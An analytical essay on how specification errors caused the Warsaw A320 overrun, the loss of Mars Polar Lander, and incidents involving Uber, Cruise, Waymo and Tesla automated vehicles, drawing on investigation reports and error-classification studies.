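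An A320 stops using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, so that the plane's weight presses on its wheels. The reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that open fully in flight can cause a crash, so the A320's computers kept both locked until certain readings showed that the plane was on the ground. The pilots could not override the lock.

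| System | Readings the computers required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the main wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The main wheels on both sides turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

The crew leaned the plane to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched the runway first. The Polish commission that investigated the accident used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed almost second by second.

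| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right shock absorber compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully open |
| about 13 | about 1,830 m | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
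| 31 | 2,800 m | Plane leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 m | Plane hits an embankment |

The pilot pressed the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down, but nothing happened, and he asked his colleague to help. When the left shock absorber compressed, 1,275 metres of wet runway remained. Near the end he tried to steer around an embankment, but the plane's nose turned while the plane kept sliding in almost the same direction. The training captain in the right-hand seat died in the impact. A passenger in the front row lost consciousness and died in the smoke, unnoticed by the people escaping. The other 68 people survived.

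### Why the computers missed the landing

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996), who had been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, calculated the weight on the wheels from the recorded data and some estimates of his own. At 152 knots, roughly the speed at first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the plane's roughly 59 tonnes, leaving 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, which could compress one shock absorber but not two. By the time the left one compressed, the speed had fallen to 136 knots and the load on the wheels had risen to 17.6 tonnes.

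The crew landed with the plane tilted to one side, which lengthened the delay but did not fully explain it. Leyman calculates that even with the wings level, the plane would have needed about four seconds to slow enough to compress both shock absorbers.

The designers also let wheel speed trigger the spoilers, in case the shock absorbers did not compress. But a lightly loaded tyre on a flooded runway can aquaplane, riding up on the water instead of gripping the runway, and then the wheel does not spin up to speed. The lack of weight that kept the shock absorbers from compressing therefore also kept the wheels from spinning up.

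There was no implementation fault in this case. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers opened when their conditions were met and not before.

How to classify the failure in the 1993 Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw depends on which text counts as the specification. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* examines the manual that Airbus gave to pilots, which says that armed spoilers extend at "MLG touch down", the touchdown of the main landing gear, if the engine levers are in the right position. The rule was sensible, and nobody at Warsaw would have wanted a different one. If the manual is the specification, the failure was syntactic, because the computers relied on sensor readings that did not correctly identify this touchdown. Ladkin recommends writing "sensed touchdown" for the computer's internal value, so that readers don't confuse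 it with the event on the runway.

An engineer who starts from the first table will conclude instead that the failure was semantic. The rule was "Open the spoilers when both shock absorbers have compressed", and the computers correctly registered that the left one had not. The rule left out a way of landing that people would have wanted it to cover. Both engineers would still point to the same false assumption, that a plane on the runway will promptly load both main legs or spin up both sets of wheels.

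The recorder data don't show exactly when the left tyres touched the runway. The recorder logged the state of the landing gear switches, so the figure of 1,525 metres shows where the left shock absorber compressed, and the tyres may have touched down earlier. The plane was within one degree of level from three seconds after first contact. If the left tyres were already rolling on the runway before the shock absorber compressed, the reading was wrong even as a sign of "left wheels on the ground", and the syntactic diagnosis is stronger. If they were still just above the runway, the readings were accurate and the designers' mistake was to require both legs to register contact.

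The designers also had reason to make the test for "landed" strict. Any such test can miss a real landing or accept a false one, and accepting weaker evidence makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. If the lock opened too readily, the spoilers might deploy in the air. That risk doesn't excuse the nine-second delay, but it means the logic was a compromise between two dangers rather than an oversight.

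### Logic, speed, wind and runway

The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions after they had heard about the windshear. It added that the braking design had limited what the crew could do and that their manual contained too little information about how much extra runway a fast landing needs. Many commentators, especially computer specialists, blamed the braking logic instead.

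Leyman tested these explanations by removing one factor at a time from his model and recalculating how far from the start of the runway the plane would have stopped. The runway was about 2,800 metres long.

| Single change | Calculated stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Excess speed within Lufthansa's 20-knot limit | 2,700 m |
| No delay in braking and spoilers | 2,745 m |
| Normal friction for a wet runway | 2,910 m |
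| Tailwind within the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 m |

Leyman estimates that different logic would have stopped the plane with about 55 metres to spare, but he describes some of his inputs as guesses, so that margin is too small to be conclusive. In his discussion, he says that logic like that of the later A330 and A340, which need only one main leg and the nose wheel on the ground, would have shortened the landing to 2,510 metres. In his table, however, that figure also depends on removing the aquaplaning. With better logic, the plane would have reached the embankment much more slowly even if it had still left the runway.

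The factors in the table interact. If the crew had kept their airspeed and the tailwind within the airline's limits, the lower speed alone would have brought the stopping point to 2,690 metres. But the wings would also have produced less lift at that speed, so both shock absorbers would have compressed at once in a level landing, and Leyman puts the resulting stopping point at 2,225 metres. Similarly, without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers early, and the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,350 metres, compared with the table's 2,910 metres for better friction alone.

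Leyman suggests that the high speeds are "relatively more likely" to have been a cause than the logic because they came first, as inputs to the braking sequence. This isn't persuasive, because the logic was in the computers before the plane left Frankfurt, and the order of two necessary conditions doesn't determine which matters more. His comparison of the logic with the manuals is more convincing. He calculates that the logic worked at speeds up to 23 knots above normal. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3, in weather where gusts could easily exceed that. The crew crossed the threshold area at about 29 knots above normal, outside both limits, but anyone who had compared Lufthansa's manual with the design before the accident could have seen how small the margin was.

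Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the accident qualitatively, by drawing a graph of the events and conditions in the official report. They connected two of them only if the first was a causal factor of the second under a test from the philosopher David Lewis. A is a causal factor of B if, in the nearest possible world where A did not happen, B did not happen either. For example, if the embankment had not been there, the plane would not have hit it. They worked backwards from the accident until they reached factors with no further cause in the report.

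Höhl and Ladkin ended up with 16 of these starting points, including three that they marked as uncertain. Among the 16 are the braking logic, the water on the runway, the crew's handling of the approach, the weather reporting, and what the crew expected the brakes to do. Two more, the embankment and the runway surface, appear in the body of the official report but not in its statement of causes, and Höhl and Ladkin call this omission a mistake in reasoning. They argue that with a clear area beyond the runway, the overrun might have been an incident without deaths. They also note that the Polish authorities, who wrote the report, controlled both the embankment and the runway surface, but they draw no conclusion from this.

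Their test shows that the logic was a necessary condition, but it can't show whether the logic was the main one because it doesn't rank the 16 factors. It also relies on the analysts' judgement about what the nearest possible world would be like. Leyman's numbers give a partial ranking, in which the logic and the excess speed are nearly equal.

Leyman had heard of two changes made after the accident, but only through informal contacts. Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces the lift that kept the weight off the wheels. Airbus introduced new logic that partly reduces lift immediately on touchdown but still lets the plane take off again if the pilots abandon the landing. The second change softens the choice between the two dangers, because the computers can respond partially to weak evidence, which does less harm than a full response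 if the evidence is wrong.

### Mars Polar Lander

The Warsaw investigators had two flight recorders, a surviving pilot and the wreck, but those who investigated the loss of Mars Polar Lander had no data from its descent. The NASA lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, apparently working normally, and stopped transmitting shortly before it entered the atmosphere, as planned. It should have resumed transmitting from the surface, but no one received another signal.

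*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the findings of a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA. The board traced the probable cause to how the software detected touchdown. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of the first contact, because an engine still running after that could tip the lander over. A signal from one leg was enough to trigger the shutdown, in case the lander came down at an angle.

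Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs swung out from their folded position. The board reconstructed how such a signal could destroy the lander:

1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs unfold. The jolt makes at least one sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two "contact" readings in a row, it stores the result "touched down" for that leg.
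3. The jolt dies away and the sensor reads "no contact" again, but no line of code clears the stored result.
4. About a minute later, radar shows that the lander is 40 metres up. The software now checks whether any sensor is stuck on "contact", so that it can ignore a broken one. The sensor reads normally and passes.
5. From this point the software may act on a touchdown. It finds a stored result of "touched down" from a healthy sensor and cuts the engines.

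The lander would then have fallen the remaining 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The check in step 4 worked as intended, but it tested the sensor's current reading, while step 5 relied on a result stored a minute earlier. Engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the problem by adding one line that resets the stored result each time the software reads the sensor. An engineer writing in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, worked through the logic by hand and confirmed the board's account.

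### How the protection was lost

The people who wrote the requirements for the whole spacecraft specified that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height they later raised to 40 meters. JPL's board explains that they meant this clause to guard against broken sensors and brief false signals, but the clause mentioned neither danger. When engineers copied the touchdown requirements into the separate document for the software, they left out only this clause.

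The board says that the omission may have led the programmers to let the software store a touchdown before the 40-metre mark, and may explain why nobody tested for it. Another requirement had made the problem possible. Earlier missions had run into trouble when the load on the processor jumped, so the engineers had the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, long before anyone needed the readings. This created the minute in which the false signal could do harm.

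Testing could also have found the mistake. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's lessons-learned collection, records that no test plan included a check for immunity to false signals. It adds that engineers did not repeat a full test of the leg deployment after correcting a wiring fault.

After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might go wrong with Mars Polar Lander before it landed. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but had no concerns after Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them. Running the software with a simulated false signal would have shown them how it actually behaved, rather than how it was supposed to behave.

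The three questions are harder to answer clearly here than for Warsaw. If the software document is the specification, there was no implementation fault, since nothing in the board's account suggests that the program departed from it. If the spacecraft-level requirements are the specification, the answer depends on what "use" means. The software arguably satisfied the clause because it did not act on the engines before 40 metres, but it arguably broke it by storing a touchdown indication based on earlier readings.

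The Mars lander's failure was syntactic because two consecutive readings at any height could count as "touchdown", and an unfolding leg could produce them. The opposite error occurred at Warsaw, where the computers failed to detect a real touchdown. The Mars failure was also semantic, and the evidence of intent is unusually good because a written rule required the software to disregard early signals. That rule never reached the programmers. Someone with no knowledge of Mars or magnetic sensors could have found the omission by comparing, line by line, the document that contained the rule with the one the programmers used.

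### Probable, not proven

The board based its case on tests of the legs. A false signal always covers two consecutive readings if it lasts at least 20 milliseconds, and never does if it lasts less than 10. Between those lengths, the outcome depends on when the readings fall. If their timing is random, a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance of covering two.

Many tests with a development model and with the lander's own legs had produced false signals that lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. Because the model's legs were worn from repeated use, the investigators also unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. Each test included one signal long enough to shut down the engines regardless of its timing. Six of the deployment tests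 produced no false signal, though the board had reason to suspect a faulty sensor or leg in those.

This is strong evidence that the lander would have crashed this way if it was still working at 40 metres, but it doesn't show that the lander got that far. The board considered 33 possible failures and classed seven as plausible, including a steep or rocky landing site, loss of control during the descent, and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. It found the evidence for a premature shutdown "compelling" and had little doubt that this was the probable cause, but said that no flight data supported the finding and that it couldn't rule out the other causes.

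Flight data were missing because the project had left out the equipment for sending data during the descent to save money. It had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander and refused to spend anything that did not directly help to land safely. The board thought this made sense for the single mission but not for a programme that intended to land again. Its first recommendation for the 2001 lander was to send data during the descent.

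### How common specification errors are

Two famous accidents are too few to show how often specifications are at fault, so researchers have tried to find out by collecting many errors and assigning each to a cause.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the NASA spacecraft Voyager (134 errors) and Galileo (253). She recorded what was wrong with the program in each case and traced it to a human error and a weakness in the way the team worked. About half of the errors were safety-related, meaning they could have had serious consequences for the spacecraft. Most of these were functional errors, in which the software did the wrong thing, rather than errors in exchanging data with other parts of the system. Engineers' failure to recognise what was required caused 62% of these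 functional errors on Voyager and 79% on Galileo. Very few errors of any kind were slips confined to one piece of code.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* (1995, second edition 2003) examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, not all of them run by software, and classified each by the stage of work in which the primary cause arose.

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
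|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Safety textbooks have long cited the 44% figure. The 34 incidents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The Executive warned against generalising from so few cases.

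Lutz and Carmen Mikulski (2004) classified nearly 200 critical anomalies on seven operating spacecraft and found that they often revealed previously unknown requirements. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), NASA's Lorraine Prokop collected 55 prominent incidents from 1962 onwards. She attributed 40% to missing code, meaning that a requirement or capability was absent or the software could not handle an unforeseen situation.

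These percentages measure different things. Lutz's category of unrecognised requirements can include cases where a programmer misunderstood a correct document, which would count here as implementation faults. Prokop's category of absent code can include omissions by programmers as well as by whoever wrote the requirements. And a scheme that assigns each incident one primary cause can't represent an accident like Warsaw, where Höhl and Ladkin found 16 starting points. One analyst might classify it as a specification failure and another as an operational failure, and both could defend the choice.

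The counts also depend on how the errors were selected. The errors Lutz studied had survived earlier tests of individual pieces of code. Those tests are good at catching programmers' slips, so requirements errors make up a larger share of what is left, even if programmers originally made far more mistakes than the people who wrote the requirements. The other collections start from errors that led to incidents, and Prokop's starts from incidents that became well known. None of them can show what proportion of specifications contain a dangerous error, because nobody counted the flawed specifications whose systems never encountered a situation that would have exposed the flaw.

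Hindsight probably also raises the share of accidents attributed to inadequate specification. Once people know how a system failed, they can always think of a requirement that would have prevented the failure. Someone coding accident causes can guard against this by checking what information the designers had at the time. For Mars Polar Lander, engineers had measured the false signals, and the safeguard was already in a document. For Warsaw, Leyman's comparison shows that the margin was thin, but not whether anyone at Airbus or Lufthansa had considered a landing so fast, on so much water, with one wing low. Without that evidence, a coder who enters "inadequate specification" may be inferring it mainly from the fact that the plane ran off the runway.

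## Investigations of self-driving cars and driver assistance

A self-driving car records far more about how it operates than the A320 or Mars Polar Lander did. Its logs show how the software classified each nearby object, where it predicted the object would go and what commands it then sent. Investigators can often use these logs to tell whether the software applied a term in the specification to the right thing at a given moment, but they need other evidence to find out whether the rules were the ones people wanted.

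### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. A test operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

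| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
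| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it assigned no goal to unknown objects. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. The woman was walking across the road, but after most of the changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was, because a single position gives no speed or direction. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the road with the traffic.

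The answer to question 2 is therefore no, because the terms did not all pick out the things they name. The software never labeled her a "pedestrian", and it repeatedly treated an object it had been tracking for seconds as "new". The answer to question 1 appears to be yes, since the system reported no failures during the trip and the NTSB describes its responses as following from the design.

The NTSB gives two different accounts of the misclassification. In its factual section, it says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing there, and it lists the failure to recognise her as a separate limitation. The second account fits the rest of the report better, because the NTSB also says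 the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks if it kept the right label long enough to measure her movement. On this reading, the syntactic failure and the missing rule about jaywalkers were separate defects, and correcting the label alone might have made up for the missing rule.

A third rule governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, it braked up to those limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to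 make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

Removing the one-second delay would have helped less than it seems. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any brake lag, suggests that the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph because its braking could build up only slowly. If braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 20 to 25 mph.

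Uber introduced the delay deliberately, unlike the gap about jaywalkers, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The designers of the A320's spoilers faced the same sort of compromise. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to the lack of other protection, especially the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

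Uber relied on the operator for that protection. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. This is good evidence that Uber expected people to cross between crosswalks and intended the car to avoid them. The software's rules didn't include this intent, so the answer to question 3 is no for the software alone.

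Uber could argue that the specification covered the car and its operator together, and that the operator was responsible for avoiding jaywalkers. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this argument depends on the domain assumption that the operator is watching the road. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators.

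Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

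After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and removed the delay. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But that version included all the changes, so the result does not show which of them would have saved her.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

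On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she survived.

Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined how Cruise dealt with officials afterwards, and the engineering firm Exponent had looked for the technical cause. Exponent traced the second movement through four steps:

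1. Just before the impact, the lidars that tracked nearby objects could pick up only the woman's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her.
2. The collision software used this position to work out which part of the car had hit her. It recorded an impact on the side, although she was in front.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over and stops in the outermost lane.
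4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of the lane had the wrong label on its map. The software therefore rejected the place where the car was standing and drove on.

The pull-over rule was meant to get a car out of traffic after a minor collision. Here a wrong reading triggered it, and the car made a woman's injuries worse by following it. If either the location of the impact or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. It stopped after 20 feet only because her body held back one of the wheels, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

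As in Tempe, the software did not classify the woman consistently. However, Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the second movement, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person. The failure was still syntactic, but the term at fault was "side impact" rather than "pedestrian". A detector that labelled her perfectly would not have helped if it had got her location wrong.

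Exponent found no sign of hardware failures or software faults. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond implementation defects to functional insufficiencies, the category used in ISO 21448. But the mislabelled map complicates the answer to question 1. If the map is part of what Cruise built, it did not meet any sensible specification of a map, so the crash did involve an implementation fault.

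Question 3 is whether the rule would have been right if the woman really had been at the side of the car. Since the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, the rule let a car drive on after hitting someone with its side, before anyone had checked where that person was. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without their approval, and Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. This makes a strong case that the failure was also semantic, but the case is incomplete because Cruise blacked out the tables of its collision responses, so outsiders can't check whether the rule had other conditions.

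Koopman and Exponent disagree more about the first impact. Exponent says the taxi may not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and Exponent calculates that the taxi could have avoided her by starting to brake as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, which left more than two seconds to react. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. Exponent's conclusion is more plausible for a human driver, because it estimates that a person would need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

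### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, one of Waymo's driverless taxis in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to Good Morning America, the agency planned to examine "how the system is designed to comply" with school bus laws and whether the system could follow them. The first issue resembles question 3, and the second includes questions 1 and 2.

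Waymo said that it had found a software issue that contributed to the incidents. As Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports, its cars might slow down or stop for a bus but then keep going. At least three different defects could produce this pattern:

- The rule might require the car to stop but not to remain stopped. This would be a semantic failure, like the surveillance formula that a robot satisfies by visiting each window once.
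- The detector might lose the flashing lights or the stop arm when the car is close to the bus, which would be a syntactic failure.
- The rule and the detector might both be sound and the code might release the brakes too early, which would be an implementation fault.

The phrase "software issue" covers all three.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the district says five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place to solve the problem. Waymo was still installing the new software until 17 November, so these five don't prove that it failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that officials in Austin pointed to at least three incidents after that date. Waymo said the new software handled these situations better than human drivers do.

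On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* cites filings showing that all of them had received the new software by 17 November. The recall therefore documented a change that Waymo had already made.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses in 2026. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the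 bus. Nobody was hurt. The school district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

This sequence seems to differ from the one Waymo described in the autumn. The car stopped and asked the right question, but then relied on a wrong answer. For the system as a whole, including the worker, the failure was syntactic, because the system did not classify a school bus whose signals were active as a "school bus with active signals". The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor image or too little time, or may simply have made a mistake.

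The rules may also have been at fault, because they let the car drive off after one worker answered "No", with the stop arms still in front of it. If the car's sensors were detecting the arms at that moment, the designers had allowed a person hundreds of miles away to overrule good evidence. If the sensors were not detecting them, asking for help was reasonable, but driving on after a single answer was still risky. Only the car's logs can show whether the sensors were detecting the arms. In early September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause.

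### Tesla's rolling stop, 2022

Tesla's case differs from the others because the company wrote down exactly what it had designed its cars to do. In October 2020, it gave some users of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), a function called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a form that Tesla completed, explains that a car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph. All seven of these conditions had to hold:

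1. The function was enabled in the settings.
2. The junction was an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would stop completely. Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system that may disobey* notes that rolling through a stop sign violates most state laws. After meeting NHTSA twice in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function with a software update. On the form, it estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which makes sense because the defect was part of the design.

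Questions 1 and 2 are easy to answer here. In the form's section on the cause of the defect, Tesla describes the function working as designed, and nothing in the form suggests that the cars misidentified junctions or traffic. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or warranty claims connected with the defect. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla nevertheless told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed.

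A similar complaint appeared a year later in NHTSA's notice for a recall of 362,758 Teslas, which gave several examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions, including failure to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). The list is not enough to tell whether the cars were following a rule or failing to follow one, whereas the 2022 form was, because it gave the conditions under which the behaviour occurred.

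### Whose intent counts

Question 3 has at least three possible answers for the rolling stop. Tesla's engineers intended the cars to do this, so the rules were right by that standard. Drivers who left the function on may have wanted it too, since the first condition gave them a choice. State legislatures, which represent everyone else at the junction, required cars to stop.

There was a semantic failure by the third standard but not by the first two. The fault lay in the requirement, because Tesla had left out something the law demanded. The designers' specification closely matched their intention, but they had no right to carry out that intention on public roads.

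Lawmakers had considered stop signs and published a rule for them before Tesla wrote its own, whereas the library board had never discussed the book of war photographs. A developer who disagrees with the law can campaign to change it, but a pedestrian at the junction never agreed to the developer's version.

The law is therefore a good source of intent for cars, because it represents the interests of people who had no part in writing the specification. It works best when it is precise, as when it requires a car to stop completely at a stop sign or to wait for a school bus that has stopped with its arms out. In the Waymo case, the company, the school district and the state agreed that the cars should have waited, though people can still disagree about what went wrong inside the machine.

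The law is less clear in Cruise's case. Before the Nissan hit the woman, she walked through the taxi's lane while the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation of California's traffic rules and emphasises the words that tell drivers to reduce their speed. But the same sentence also allows "any other action" necessary to safeguard the pedestrian. A programmer who turned it into a rule would have to decide whether a confident prediction can replace slowing down, because the text doesn't specify this.

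The woman in the Tempe case was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, but this doesn't show that the software was right to make no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber's operator training is better evidence because it shows that Uber did not want its cars to hit them. A company's intent can therefore be stricter than the law, as Uber's was, or looser, as Tesla's was. When the two differ, the stricter standard seems better for judging a specification that puts bystanders at risk. Courts decide liability separately, under their own rules.

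### What the evidence could and could not settle

The four cases support diagnoses of different strength.

| Case | Did the program follow its specification? | Did the terms pick out the right things? | Did the rules express what people meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Apparently yes | No | No, unless the operator's role is included |
| Cruise | No fault found, apart from the map label | No | Probably not |
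| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Tesla | Yes | No sign of a problem | Yes for Tesla, no for lawmakers |

One page of design conditions was enough in Tesla's case because the company did not dispute how the function worked. The form does not say why Tesla included the function, and Hill (2022), in *Tesla recalls 54,000 models with FSD Beta for rolling stop functionality*, remarks that the reason is unknown. Engineers might have wanted the cars to drive more like people or to annoy the drivers behind them less, and internal discussions would probably show which.

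The Uber investigation needed several kinds of evidence. The logs showed the changing labels, Uber's description of its software explained why each change erased the record of the woman's movement, and interviews and training records showed what Uber had expected of its operators. Investigators also had to check the interviews. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB is a public body with no stake in the result, although it relied on Uber for the playback of the sensor data and the simulation of the repaired software.

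Exponent had similar access to Cruise's car. It inspected the vehicle, went through the recordings frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers. But Cruise hired Exponent, supplied its data and removed much of the technical detail before publication. Exponent also says it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design. Its finding about the side impact is credible because the published sequence of events is internally consistent and reflects badly on Cruise. Its more favourable finding, that the first impact may have been unavoidable, deserves more caution.

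Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it could not establish what the remote assistance staff had seen. According to notes from an earlier internal interview, one worker said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman concludes that the staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this because Cruise had laid off the two workers, and one declined an interview while the other did not reply. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was also a client.

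Regulators depended on the company in the same way. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it aloud. They had trouble with their internet connection in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permits. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but it could not determine which video the department had seen. An official who knew only about the first impact would have had no reason to ask about the pull-over rule.

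In Waymo's case, by contrast, outsiders discovered the violations. A television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of the first one, and cameras on Austin's school buses filmed others. The videos show what the cars did, but not whether the fault was in a rule or a detector. Carscoops observed that NHTSA's listing for the recall lacked the usual safety recall report, the document that made Tesla's case clear.

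The incident counts also don't show how reliable the cars were. Twenty illegal passes would be alarming if Waymo's cars had met 50 stopped buses, but much less so if they had met 50,000. Testing Waymo's claim that its software does better than human drivers would require the number of encounters for both groups on the same streets and at the same times of day.

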